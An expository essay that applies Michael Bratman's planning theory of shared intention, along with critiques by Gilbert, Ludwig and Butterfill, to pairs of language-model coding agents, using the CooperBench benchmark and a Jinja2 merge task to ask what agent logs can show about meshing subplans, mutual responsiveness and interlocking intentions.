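# Meshing subplans and mutual responsiveness as tests for shared intention among AI agents

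## The planning theory of shared intention and the agent teams it is applied to

People have a shared intention when they intend to do something together, such as sing a duet or take a trip. Philosophers of action use the concept to distinguish joint action from cases in which several people merely act at the same time and place. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, explains shared intention as a pattern in individuals' ordinary intentions and plans, which consists in how the intentions refer to one another and how the plans fit together. His account doesn't require a group mind or a special kind of attitude.

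Bratman developed his conditions with humans in mind, but they have become relevant to software because developers now run language models in teams. A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as files, commands and messages. An agent team is two or more such agents working on tasks whose results must fit together. The agents write plans, send each other messages about them and sometimes revise them, so the log of a run contains evidence relevant to each condition.

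### Walking together and walking side by side

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of joint action, gives the standard example of people on a crowded pavement who slow down, step aside and speed up in response to one another, and mostly do not collide. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, agrees that this takes complex mutual responsiveness but denies that these people are walking together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, describes two friends walking down Fifth Avenue together while a third person, the Stranger, happens to walk alongside them at about the same speed, and none of the three bump into each other. The question is what connects the friends to each other but not to the Stranger.

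Smooth coordination is not enough for shared intention, even when it is common knowledge. The two friends and the Stranger may each be doing what suits them best given what the others do, and all three may know this. Bratman imagines that the Stranger would like to delay one of the friends but sees no way to do it without physical interference, and so walks on. The Stranger expects that they will all keep walking but does not aim at it, and would prevent it given the chance.

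People can make the same movements whether or not they are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case of John Searle's in which people in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and dancers then make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Searle concluded that each dancer has a "we-intention", a basic attitude that differs in kind from the intentions of someone acting alone. Gilbert explains the difference by a joint commitment, which gives each party a claim on the other. If Jack walks so fast that Sue cannot keep up, for example, Sue may rebuke him. Bratman agrees that people who act together usually owe each other something, but he traces this to familiar moral obligations that arise from promises and assurances, so on his view two singers who have told each other "no obligations" can still sing a duet.

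Bratman's own explanation of shared intention uses only the kind of intention that a person planning alone already has, but with content that refers to the other person. He offers it for what he calls modest sociality, meaning small groups in which no member has authority over another, such as a duet but not an orchestra under a conductor.

### How one person's plans work

In Bratman's 2022 example, someone plans to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan creates a more immediate problem, getting an airline ticket, and rules out a ticket to Paris. It leaves open how to get from the airport to the sister's house. Plans are normally partial in this way because people have limited time to work out details in advance and often know more later.

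Norms of rationality govern how a planner fills in the gaps in a plan. Means-end coherence requires the planner to settle in good time on the steps the plan needs. Consistency requires the planner's plans to fit with one another and with the planner's beliefs, so that the planner could combine the plans into one larger plan and carry it out (Bratman calls this combining "agglomeration"). Stability requires the planner to resist reconsidering a plan when nothing new has come to light.

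Wanting and expecting carry no such demands. A person can want two incompatible things without being irrational, and a socially awkward guest who expects to offend someone at a party does not have to work out how. But someone who intends a result is under pressure to find means to it and to discard options that would block it. *Acting with AI* (2026), which applies Bratman's theory to the question of who is liable when a person and an AI system together cause harm, relies on the same contrast. It treats plans as commitments that shape later reasoning, not merely as predictions of what the agent will do.

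A story in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates what happens to an artificial planner without these norms. A household robot called Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean the house, then leaves the mop when a friend asks it to clear snow off a car, and finishes nothing. After a software update, it keeps its commitments but puts off each one until the last moment, and it reaches the grocery store minutes after closing time. Another update stops the delays, but Bobby then accepts an order at noon to clean the house, which takes three hours, although it has already agreed to go shopping at two. It cannot reschedule, so there is no dinner.

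Van Zee and colleagues turn the remedy into logic. An intention is a pair of an action and a time, and a set of intentions is coherent with an agent's beliefs if the agent can believe it possible to carry out all of them jointly. Suppose Bobby has enough money for food or for cleaning equipment but not for both. With ◇₀ for "it is possible at time 0 that", its beliefs are

◇₀ do(food)₀ ∧ ◇₀ do(equip)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀ (do(food)₀ ∧ do(equip)₁).

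Bobby can make either purchase but not both, so Bobby may intend only one of them. This rule is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence. It forbids intending to cook while believing that there will be no ingredients, but it does not require Bobby to have settled how to get them. The distinction between individually and jointly possible plans also matters when the plans belong to two different agents.

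### The five conditions

Bratman approaches shared intention by asking what it does. It coordinates what the parties do and plan in pursuit of a joint activity, J for short, and it gives them a framework for bargaining and deliberating about how to J. He then looks for a structure of individual intentions that would do this work if each person simply followed the norms of individual planning. In the 2022 lecture the structure has five parts. With two people travelling to Boston as the joint activity, they are these:

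1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they do so. The intentions interlock.
3. Each intends that they do so by way of subplans that mesh, and by way of mutual responsiveness that tracks the joint trip.
4. Each one's intention is set to persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. This is persistence interdependence.
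5. The facts in 1 to 4 are largely out in the open: each traveller is in a position to know them from evidence.

The first condition uses "together" in a weak sense, in which two people who merely sit on the same plane travel to Boston together. If the word already meant full joint action, the account would presuppose what it sets out to explain. The second condition excludes a traveller who plans to get the other person to Boston by throwing them into the trunk of a car. This traveller intends that both go, but the other person's intention plays no part in the plan.

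A subplan is one party's plan for how the joint activity, or its own part in it, is to go. Subplans mesh when they can all be carried out together. This is the same requirement that Bobby's two purchases failed, applied to two planners instead of one. Subplans need not be identical to mesh. In Bratman's 2008 example of a trip to New York, one traveller counts on the other's intention to go but means to trick the other, who wants to drive, into taking the train. Their intentions interlock, but the third condition still fails. That condition requires the travellers to intend that their subplans mesh, which they can do before the subplans actually mesh. In a later lecture, Bratman (2014) notes that the subplans may not fit yet, and that the intention to make them fit can frame the bargaining that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise observes that Bratman does not explicitly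 require the subplans to mesh in fact. An accidental fit would not be enough, because the parties might not be disposed to restore it if it broke down.

Parties are mutually responsive in intention when each forms and revises its plans in light of the other's, and in action when each adjusts what it is doing to what the other is doing. Both kinds of responsiveness have to track the joint activity. Bratman's contrast case is two soldiers fighting to the death, who respond closely to each other but have no joint end that their responses serve.

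Persistence interdependence can arise because going alone would be no fun, because each traveller needs the other's help to board the plane, or because the two have exchanged promises. Bratman also uses the condition to answer an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher David Velleman. The objection is that people can intend only what they take to be theirs to settle, and neither traveller can settle what both of them do. Bratman replies that if each intention sustains the other, each traveller can be confident that, while their own intention lasts, the other's will too and the trip will take place. He holds that intending requires no more control than that. Whether this leaves the other person's decision free enough is still disputed.

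The conditions work through the norms of individual planning. If one traveller knows that the other needs help with the luggage, means-end coherence creates pressure to help, because the first traveller's intention includes the other's taking part. Consistency creates pressure against getting in the other's way. No separate norm of cooperation is needed here, and the travellers may have different reasons for making the trip. They need not have the conditions consciously in mind. Bratman allows the explicit thought to be just "that we do this together", with the rest present as dispositions, including a tendency to react with an "oh darn it" on noticing a failure to support the other's part. He presents the whole list of conditions as sufficient for shared intention, but not as necessary.

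### How the list changed between 1992 and 2022

Bratman's 1992 paper "Shared Cooperative Activity", the first version of his theory, analysed a kind of activity and not yet the intention behind it. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises the three marks of this activity as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support, which is a readiness to help the other do its part. The 1992 analysis also included intended meshing of subplans and common knowledge. Mutual support was hard to define because one party may help only if it gets its own way about how to proceed. Bratman therefore required only what he called minimal cooperative stability, a commitment to help in at least some of the circumstances where cooperation calls for it.

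"Shared Intention" (1993) analyses the intention by itself and drops the requirement of mutual support. It requires that each party intends that they J, that each intends that they J in accordance with and because of both parties' intentions and meshing subplans, and that all this is common knowledge. By 2008 Bratman's account had seven elements, including persistence interdependence, which had not been a separate condition in 1993. The list again included a disposition to help, but he now treated it as something that an intention in favour of the joint activity normally brings with it, provided that the help is needed and not too burdensome.

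The fullest statement of the planning theory is Bratman's 2014 book *Shared Agency*. Ludwig sets out its conditions in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*. The parties have interlocking intentions that depend on each other to persist. The parties believe this, and they believe that the intentions will lead to the joint activity if they persist. All of this is common knowledge. The shared intention must also lead to the joint activity through public mutual responsiveness in intention and action. Ludwig points out that Bratman earlier treated mesh as a basic requirement, but in the book derives it from the requirement that each party intend to proceed by mutual responsiveness.

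The 2022 lecture again presents mesh and responsiveness side by side, no longer lists the belief condition separately, and replaces common knowledge in the strict sense with evidence-based access. Mutual support appears only as a consequence, in the luggage example, so anyone testing for it in an agent team has to look for it separately. Since 2008, responsiveness has had two roles. It is part of what each party intends, and it is also how intention actually leads to joint action. A log can show the second role fairly directly, but the first has to be inferred from it.

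### Two coding agents and a merge

A language model produces only text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the available tools and a history of the work so far. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness then runs the command or edits the file and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the model ends the task or reaches a limit. At any step, then, an agent's information about its partner is limited to what the prompt contains.

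*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks for pairs of such agents, built from 12 open-source libraries in four languages. The researchers ran the tasks with five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each task starts from a fixed state of a library and gives each agent one feature to add. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature. The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for every pool of features. They also wrote a separate solution for each feature, and in 77.3% of the tasks the two separate solutions conflict.

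One task uses Jinja2, a library for filling templates with data. Two agents each have to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups, for example users by city. The first agent's option, `case_sensitive`, decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The second agent's option, `reverse`, lists the groups in descending order. The function can have both options, but both have to be added to the same few lines, where the function lists its parameters.

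Each agent works in its own container, a computing environment with a separate copy of the code, and cannot see into the other's. The agents can communicate only through a message tool. When one sends a message, the harness stores it in a database and adds it to the other's prompt at the next step. The agents do not take turns, and each may take up to 100 actions. They learn from their prompt that another agent is working in parallel, that the two sets of changes will be merged, and that they must prevent conflicts. The prompt also contains a plan for implementing the feature and instructions to announce their approach early, with exact files and line ranges, and to send a summary before they stop.

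After both agents have stopped, the harness tries to merge their work using git, which compares each copy with the common starting point. If only one agent has changed a block of lines, git takes that agent's version. If both have changed the same block in different ways, it reports a conflict. Khatua and colleagues added two fallbacks so that formatting differences would not count as failures of cooperation. The harness first tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small language model that they trained to clean up trivial conflicts. Finally, it runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass, regardless of which agent wrote which part.

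Anthropic's documentation for its commercial coding tool Claude Code distinguishes subagents, which report their results to a main agent, from agent teams, whose members share a task list, claim work from it and write to each other directly. Subagents under a main agent resemble the orchestra with its conductor. A team's task list is a shared record that every member can read and change, so agents can coordinate without writing to one another. The CooperBench pair has neither a leader nor a shared record, which makes it close to the small groups of equals that Bratman's theory is about.

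### Where each condition would show in a run

For the pair working on Jinja2, J is producing one merged version of the library in which both new options work. Two programmers could do this without cooperating, so the description is neutral about cooperation, as the first condition requires.

How each agent treats the other's option would show whether it intends that they J. Care about line numbers is weak evidence, because an agent that pursues only its own feature also has reason to avoid a merge conflict, which would make both features fail. Steps that serve only the partner's feature are stronger evidence, such as asking what the other option has to do or checking that one's own change leaves it working.

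Interlocking would show in how an agent intends the partner's option to be added to the code. The agent could write both options into its own copy without telling the partner, and so reach the joint result while bypassing the partner, like the driver who reaches Boston with the passenger in the trunk. The same edit is harmless if the partner has agreed to that division of labour, so one has to read the agents' messages to judge it.

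The agents' intention to mesh their subplans would appear in messages that propose how to fit the two changes together, and especially in what the agents do after one of them discovers a clash. The agents are prompted to exchange line ranges, so a message containing line ranges may only show that they are following the prompt. The merge and the tests later show whether the subplans actually mesh. A clean merge establishes only that git could combine the text of the two edits. The edits may still rest on incompatible assumptions about how the function behaves, which the tests are meant to catch.

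A reader can check the log for mutual responsiveness in intention by comparing an agent's plan before and after each message, which the harness inserts at a known step. Responsiveness in action is harder to observe in this design. A walker on the pavement sees the other people move, but an agent in a sealed container learns what its partner has done only from the partner's reports, and can respond only by adjusting its next edit. Mutual support is similarly limited. An agent can answer a question, send code, or take over part of the partner's work in its own copy.

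Persistence interdependence hardly shows in an ordinary run, because neither agent has an occasion to give up the joint result while the other keeps to it. An experimenter would have to create such an occasion, for instance by telling one agent halfway through that its partner's feature is no longer wanted. That agent could sensibly continue with its own option, but it should stop the work it was doing to combine the two.

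Openness comes partly from the harness, which gives both agents the same account of the parallel work and the coming merge. Anything else must pass through the message channel. The log shows whether an agent told the other about a given plan, and whether the message reached the other's prompt before the edit that depended on it.

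## What meeting or failing a condition can show

Suppose the log of a run on the Jinja2 task looks cooperative throughout. Each agent asks what the other's option has to do, the two agree on one list of parameters, and one of them rewrites its code after the other changes its plan. Getting from this log to the claim that the agents share an intention takes an argument with four steps:

1. A group that has the whole structure of connected intentions shares an intention.
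2. Certain kinds of behaviour are good evidence for each part of the structure.
3. This team shows behaviour of those kinds.
4. So this team probably shares an intention.

Step 1 is the planning theory's philosophical claim, step 3 is read from the log, and step 2 connects the two. Behaviour is good evidence for a condition only if it would be much less likely without the condition, which depends on what else could have produced the behaviour. The line ranges that the CooperBench agents exchange are poor evidence because the agents were instructed to exchange them.

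The word "probably" in step 4 applies to all five of Bratman's conditions together, which may be less likely than any one of them alone. Suppose the evidence makes each condition 90% likely. If the conditions were independent, the probability that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Depending on how they are connected, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The conditions support one another to some extent, since an agent that intends to succeed by way of its partner's plans has reason to respond to those plans. But a single friendly message can look like evidence for several conditions at once, and a researcher who counts it each time will overestimate the probability that all five hold.

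### Sufficient but not necessary

Bratman calls his method a "strategy of sufficiency". He wants to show that creatures who can plan their own lives need nothing fundamentally new to act together. One set of sufficient conditions built from individual planning is enough to show this, though it doesn't show that every shared intention meets those conditions.

A team that fails a condition therefore can't reach step 4 by this route, but it may still share an intention. Bratman says that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function as the conditions in his model. Suppose one coding agent would keep trying to combine the two options even if its partner gave up on the joint result. The pair then lacks persistence interdependence, but a firm instruction to each agent to finish the task might still keep both intentions in place while the work lasts.

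Bratman also argues, by inference to the best explanation, that the human capacity for planning in fact underlies both individual projects and small-scale cooperation, though he regards this conclusion as open to revision. A language model may produce similar-looking plans by a different process, so a parallel claim about models would need its own evidence.

### The work a shared intention does

If other mechanisms can stand in for the conditions, we can recognise them by the roles Bratman gives to shared intention: coordinating action, coordinating planning, and framing the parties' bargaining and deliberation. When a shared intention works properly, the parties' plans also satisfy social versions of the norms on individual plans. Social consistency requires the plans to fit together across the group, and social means-end coherence requires somebody to settle each necessary step in time.

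Coordinated action is the easiest of these to look for. In the Jinja2 task, it would mean that each agent fits its edits to what the other has written or announced, in ways that help the merged function work.

Coordinated planning should be visible before either agent edits anything. Both options have to appear in the line that lists the function's parameters, so the agents need to decide who will write that line before each builds on its own version. A researcher can compare the two plans at a given point in the run and look for gaps, which are necessary steps that neither plan includes, and clashes, which are steps in one plan that block steps in the other. Bratman holds that either kind of failure would normally prevent a shared intention from guiding the parties successfully. A team with a shared intention should therefore tend to repair these failures once it notices them.

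Agents can bargain only if they disagree about something. Suppose one agent wants `reverse` to come first in the list of parameters and the other wants `case_sensitive` first. If they share an intention to produce a function with both options, they can argue about the order while treating the joint result as settled. An agent that breaks its partner's option to get its preferred order is no longer treating that result as settled. An experimenter can create such disagreements by giving the two agents conflicting preferences about a detail, and then see whether the joint result stays fixed while they argue.

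These roles also limit when a researcher can excuse a failure by appealing to "some other mechanism". If a team fails one of the conditions but still coordinates its actions and plans, and still bargains within a common aim, some other mechanism is probably responsible, and the researcher should look for it. If the team fails the condition and doesn't do these things either, there is nothing for another mechanism to explain, and the failure counts against a shared intention. A single lapse is weak evidence, because the claim is only about what shared intentions normally do, and people who intend to paint a house together sometimes fall out over the colour. Lapses in most of a team's runs are much harder to excuse.

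Filling one role of shared intention is not enough. A harness that locked each file while an agent edited it would coordinate the agents' actions to a degree by preventing some collisions. But the lock would not give them a common aim to reason from when they disagreed about how a function should behave.

### Ludwig on conditions that may not be needed

Ludwig accepts the main claims of the planning theory but argues that its list of conditions describes only one kind of collective action. He imagines a group in a high-stakes situation. Each member intends that they J by way of everyone's intentions and subplans that mesh, but thinks success is unlikely and doubts that the members' intentions depend on one another to persist. The intentions do not in fact depend on one another, but they all persist, and the group succeeds in the way its members intended.

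Ludwig argues that if the members of a group J together intentionally, their intentions are enough, and the conditions about belief, interdependence and common knowledge are not needed. If they do not J together intentionally, it is hard to see how adding those conditions would make the difference. A sufficient set of conditions would still be sufficient if it also required every member to wear an orange hat, but the hats would not help explain what makes an intention shared. Ludwig grants that Bratman's extra conditions are more relevant than hats, because they help keep the intentions stable, but he holds that an account of what constitutes shared intention should contain only what is needed.

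The strategy of sufficiency answers part of this. Ludwig agrees that a sufficient condition remains sufficient when something is added to it, so step 1 still holds. Persistence interdependence, unlike a hat, also has a role in Bratman's theory. He uses it to answer Velleman's objection that neither party can settle what both will do, so anyone who drops it needs another answer.

Ludwig's argument matters more when a team fails a condition. He mentions saboteurs who are ordered not to contact one another, to reduce the risk of discovery. They carry out a joint mission without any mutual responsiveness during it. Similarly, if two coding agents with no message channel didn't adjust to each other during a run, this would show little about whether they shared an intention, because they had no means of adjusting.

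Ludwig also asks how much mesh the parties have to intend. In one example, Sue and Jake agree to paint a house by starting on opposite sides and working clockwise, so that each paints half. They misunderstand each other slightly, and Jake starts further round than Sue expects. Each paints until reaching the other's starting point, so the house gets painted, though not in equal halves. Ludwig thinks it plausible that they intentionally painted it together, even though their subplans did not mesh completely. Bratman's 2014 book requires the parties to intend complete mesh. Ludwig suspects that this would exclude much ordinary cooperation and suggests allowing a margin for error.

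It is hard to say how wide the margin should be. Ludwig describes two gangsters from rival crime families in Miami, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows that the other plans to lure him to the same deserted lot. Their plans mesh until they get there, when each intends to force the other into the trunk of a car. They do not share an intention to go to New York. Ludwig contrasts them with someone who secretly spoils a few of a sibling's contributions to avoid being outshone, but never enough to endanger the result. He thinks the siblings do act together, but leaves open exactly where the line between the two cases falls.

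CooperBench counts a pair of agents as successful only if every test passes, so a misunderstanding as small as Sue and Jake's can make a run fail. The score measures whether the code works, and a pair can fail even if they had a shared intention.

### Gilbert on joint commitment

If Gilbert is right, step 1 is false, because a group could meet all of Bratman's conditions and still lack what makes an intention shared. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, describes Marta and José walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta has the standing to rebuke him, as Sue does with Jack, but a bystander does not. If he announces that he is going home, she may feel that he should have obtained her agreement first. People can relax the requirement to obtain agreement. Patty and Fred meet on Fifth Avenue and walk along together, with the understanding from the start that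 they will do so only as long as it suits them both, so Patty may stop whenever she likes.

On Gilbert's account, two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse that goal "as a body", which means roughly that their combined actions should resemble those of a single person who endorses it. In the basic case, they create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and this is common knowledge between them. Neither can cancel it alone, and because both made it, each has the standing to demand that the other conform. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert 2009) defines shared intention in the same way, as a joint commitment to intend something as a body. Personal intentions cannot replace this commitment, because each person can change their own at will.

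Gilbert's account also allows two people to share an aim that neither has privately. Marta may be planning to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José to complain about his knee, each hoping to end the walk. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank can still be their collective goal.

Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, replies that in this case neither of them intends that they walk to the bank. Their actual intentions would explain why the walk broke down, whereas a shared intention is supposed to explain why people's actions fit together. The agreement may give each of them grounds to criticise the other. Whether it does depends on what they owe each other, and Bratman thinks it is a mistake to treat these obligations as part of what causes the behaviour. On his view, the everyday idea of acting together has two sides, what the activity is and what the participants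 normally owe each other. Gilbert treats those obligations as part of what the activity is.

Bratman also doubts that the obligations are always present. In his lecture, he asks about people who commit torture together, and about someone whose partner has coerced or deceived them into taking part. He then considers a string quartet in which the cellist keeps in time with the viola because each player intends that they perform the piece through meshing subplans and responsiveness to the others. He thinks these intentions, together with the players' skill, can explain the performance without any belief about what they owe each other.

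The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gilbert's answer to a similar case, in which a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village. She says the obligations between them are not moral, and exist even where one partner has coerced the other. The entry adds that many philosophers find her ban on leaving without the others' agreement too strong. Some also suspect that her account is circular, since two people who openly exchange expressions of readiness already seem to be doing something together.

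An agreement between two language-model agents consists of messages, and a model can write "agreed" whether or not the agreement will influence its next edit. A researcher following Gilbert would ask whether the agents treat the agreement as binding, for example whether one asks before abandoning the plan and whether the other protests if it doesn't. A researcher following Bratman would ask whether the plan governs what each agent does next. Bratman's question is more useful for explaining why a team's work fits together, because an insincere agreement doesn't explain the fit. This doesn't show that Gilbert is wrong about what people mean when they say they are doing something together.

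The two may not be explaining the same thing. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, points out that some theorists want to explain the meaning of sentences about what "we" intend, others the structure of everyday thought about acting together, and others the causes of coordinated action. According to Butterfill, no published counterexample to Bratman's account has won wide acceptance after three decades of debate. This gives step 1 only some support, because theories that build shared intention out of individual attitudes disagree about at least six features, including whether common knowledge is necessary and whether the parties must be disposed to help each other. If each feature is either required or not, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible theories, each internally consistent, and few accepted counterexamples to help choose between them. A team that passes Bratman's test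 has a shared intention in his sense, but some of the other theories might deny that it has one.

### Are the contents too demanding?

Bratman's second and third conditions require each party to intend something complicated, and it is doubtful that people have all of it in mind when they wash the dishes together. In *Intentional joint agency*, Pacherie supports this objection with the example of young children, who appear to cooperate intentionally long before they can think about other minds in the way the standard accounts require. She proposes a less demanding notion, "shared intention lite", based on the economist Michael Bacharach's work on team reasoning, in which a person identifies with a group and asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the others will do?"

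If Pacherie is right about children, they share intentions without having Bratman's full structure. That would be a counterexample if Bratman claimed the structure was necessary, but he does not. He also answers more directly that most of the content can be tacit, carried by dispositions such as the "oh darn it" reaction. Enough of these dispositions together justify attributing the fuller content to the person.

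Language models present almost the opposite difficulty. A model can easily write out the full content of the third condition, but it is uncertain whether the model has the dispositions. An agent may satisfy the condition without ever mentioning meshing subplans, or fail it despite stating it perfectly.

Testing for tacit contents of an intention means testing an agent's dispositions, or what it would do in various circumstances. One log records what it did in only one set of circumstances. An experimenter can restart the task from the same point, change only the partner's plan or have the partner run into trouble, and compare what the agent does. Because it is easy to credit any well-coordinated pair with tacit contents, the test should require dispositions that are specific to the joint activity. For example, an agent should adjust when its partner's change of plan affects the merged function,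 but it should have no such reason to adjust when the change doesn't affect the result.

### Which teams the argument covers

Bratman's conditions are for small groups. In the lecture, he notes that interlocking and interdependence become more complicated in larger groups, and he puts those complications aside. Two agents form one pair and ten form 45, so checking every agent's intentions against every other agent's quickly becomes impractical as the group grows. Members of a large group may also know nothing about most of the others.

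Authority also limits what these conditions can show. Scott Shapiro uses the term "massively shared agency" for what corporations, armies and projects like Wikipedia do. He argues that theories modelled on small groups of committed people don't carry over to large organisations in which some members give orders and others are alienated from the aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physics student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student contributes to that effort but doesn't care about it. A subagent that receives an order from a main agent and returns a result could be in a similar position. Gilbert's account accommodates such cases more easily, because it allows people to jointly commit themselves to follow one member's decisions.

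The most important assumption is that the agents have individual intentions at all. Bratman's conditions concern how individual intentions are connected, so every verdict about an agent team depends on its members having intentions. This assumption is partly testable because Bratman identifies intentions largely by their role in planning. One can check whether an agent's plan leads it to look for means, rules out conflicting options and survives distractions. Some philosophers will count any state that plays this role as an intention, while others will require more.

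One reason for wanting more is that it is easy to attribute attitudes to things from their behaviour. Butterfill notes that decision theory, which represents choices in terms of preferences and probabilities, applies to bacteria and businesses as well as to people, and distinguishes agents who try to live up to a theory from things that a theory merely describes. In Butterfill's view, Bratman's theory could become true of two people who read it, adopted its conditions as a recipe, wrote down their intentions and eventually followed the recipe without thinking about it. Bread dough may behave exactly as a theory predicts, but it has no views, so it cannot try to live up to the theory. If a developer put Bratman's conditions into the prompts of two language-model agents, it would be unclear whether the agents were more like the two readers or more like the dough.

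Even if the agents have intentions, they may not be able to share them. Bratman allows that some creatures may plan their own activities and be good at strategic interaction but lack the capacity for shared intention. A team of language-model agents could consist of such creatures, each planning competently around the others.

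## Interlocking intentions: whether each agent intends the joint result

Bratman's interlocking condition requires each party to plan on reaching the joint result partly through the other's intention to reach it. An agent can plan competently around a partner without meeting this condition if it treats the partner as part of its surroundings, like a slow server or a locked file. To meet it on the Jinja2 task, the agent adding `case_sensitive` would have to intend that the merged function have both options, and count on its partner to intend the same thing and act on it.

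The 1993 wording, set out in *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, uses two layers to avoid the circularity that may seem to arise when two intentions refer to each other. In the first layer, each party simply intends that they J. In the second, each intends that they J because of both parties' simple intentions and the subplans that go with them. This avoids circularity because the simple intentions don't refer to anyone's intentions.

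### Same goal, forecast, own part

Two parties can have the same goal without their intentions interlocking. In *Joint Action*, Butterfill imagines two sisters leaving an aeroplane who tacitly agree to block the aisle to get revenge on a rowdy group behind them. On another plane, two strangers happen to be standing so that together they block the aisle. Each correctly expects the other to stay put for a while, and so intends that the two of them block the aisle. Both act on this intention, yet only the sisters seem to be acting together. Each stranger relies on where the other is standing, and a heavy suitcase in the same place would serve the same purpose.

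The example of the strangers also helps answer an objection by the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid, who argues that one person can intend that "we" do something only because we already intend it together. Bratman would then presuppose what he wants to explain. The lecture *A Counterexample to Bratman*, also by Butterfill, replies that each stranger intends that "we" block the aisle, although they share no intention.

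Interlocking also differs from prediction. Bratman contrasts a painter who intends that "we paint the house" with one who intends to paint because the other person will probably paint as well. If the other person doesn't turn up, the second painter has predicted wrongly and may go home, while the first has reason to try to fix the problem, such as by phoning the other person or finding a missing brush.

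A painter who intends only to paint the north wall can succeed even if the house is left half-painted. On Bratman's account, a painter who intends that the group paint the house is disposed to keep track of the whole job and to rule out options that would spoil it.

The driver with a passenger in the trunk shows what interlocking adds. Suppose the passenger also intends that the two of them make the trip. They then share a goal, and the driver intends all of it, since the plan is for both to arrive. But that plan, which Bratman describes as going together in the "mafia sense", would work just as well if the passenger wanted to stay home.

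Butterfill uses the case to test what he calls the Simple View, according to which people act together when each intends that they do so and these intentions are suitably related to their actions. A defender of the Simple View can reply that a passenger in the trunk is not travelling because of their own intention, so the view already excludes the case. The strangers in the aisle are harder to exclude, because each stands there intentionally.

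### Partners as opportunities

Butterfill also argues that intentions can interlock without being shared. In one of his cases, Ayesha and Beatrice are bitter rivals, each with one wrist handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car, and neither is strong enough to steer alone. Ayesha plans to kill them both by forcing Beatrice at gunpoint to drive over a cliff. When a jolt throws the gun out of reach, Ayesha realises that Beatrice intends the same thing. Each now intends that they drive off the cliff by way of the other's intention. Butterfill once thought this was a counterexample to Bratman but is no longer sure. One could well think that the rivals are acting together despite their hatred.

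The second attempt compares two pairs of people. Each pair has a table with a ball on it, and each person can tilt the table along only one axis. Ayesha intends that she and Ahmed make the ball hit a red square, and Ahmed intends that they make it hit a blue cross. Each intends to succeed through the other's intention, and both plans can succeed. *A Counterexample to Bratman* calls this an "unshared intention", which has the same structure as Bratman's shared intention but with two activities, J₁ and J₂, instead of one. Beatrice and Baldric are in the same position, except that they happen to have the same target, and neither makes any use of that fact.

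According to the argument, Ayesha and Ahmed are not acting as one because each treats the other's intention merely as an opportunity to exploit or a constraint to work around. Beatrice and Baldric treat each other the same way, and a coincidence that neither of them uses can't make them act as one. But they meet Bratman's 1993 conditions, so those conditions are not sufficient for shared intention. If this is right, we could confirm from a log that AI agents met all of the 1993 conditions and still not know whether they shared an intention.

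Bratman's later conditions don't obviously exclude Beatrice and Baldric. Each needs the other's axis, so each would give up if the other did, and each responds to the other's tilting in ways that bring the ball closer to the square. Blomberg replies more directly in *Shared intention and the doxastic single end condition*, arguing that each party must believe or assume that there is a single end to which each intends to contribute. Bratman's account includes this requirement only if the parties have to think of the end in the same way. That reading rules out some counterexamples, but according to Blomberg it also rules out clear cases of joint action.

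The requirement may still be too weak, because Beatrice and Baldric could believe that they have the same target and ignore that fact. An observer of coding agents should therefore look for plans that use the common aim. For example, an agent might propose one sorting routine because both agents want the same function and need the groups to be correct. By contrast, an agent that avoids lines 40 to 44 because its partner will edit them is working around a constraint.

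*Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill 2013) concludes more broadly that plans about each other's plans are neither sufficient nor necessary for acting together intentionally. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill 2016) contrasts such plans with parallel planning, in which each individual plans everything the group does. Two copies of the same language model might be good at parallel planning, since each could work out the same division of labour without asking the other. It would then be hard to test whether their intentions interlock, because neither copy's plan would need to refer to the other's.

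### Intending what someone else has to decide

Interlocking assumes that one person can intend that two people act. John Searle denied that a member of a football team could have "We are executing a pass play" as the entire content of an individual intention, since nobody can execute a pass play alone. *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman* reports that Bratman takes this denial to assume that people can intend only their own actions, which he rejects with examples from ordinary individual action. Bratman also notes that people with control over someone else can intend what that person does. Two friends painting a house, however, don't have that kind of control over each other.

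Velleman's objection concerns this more equal case. It runs as follows:

1. An intention settles a question for the person who has it.
2. If Ann intends that she and Ben paint the house together, her intention settles whether they will.
3. If her intention has settled this, Ben's intention can't settle it.
4. So if Ann intends that they paint, Ben can't rationally intend the same.

Bratman's answer relies on persistence interdependence. Suppose A stands for "Ann continues to intend that they paint", B for the same about Ben, and J for "they paint". Interdependence gives A ↔ B, other things equal. If both intentions tend to lead to the painting, then (A ∧ B) → J. Together these imply A → J and B → J. Each intention settles whether they paint by supporting the other, so steps 2 and 3 can't both be true. Ben can still change his mind, but if he does, Ann's intention lapses too.

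Bratman's condition can sound as if each person must wait for the other to go first. Abraham Roth, whom Butterfill quotes, makes a related complaint about commitments that depend on each other. If Bob is committed only if Sue is, and she only if he is, it is unclear that either is committed at all. This problem affects Bratman's condition less, because the condition concerns how intentions persist once both people have them and leaves open how they begin.

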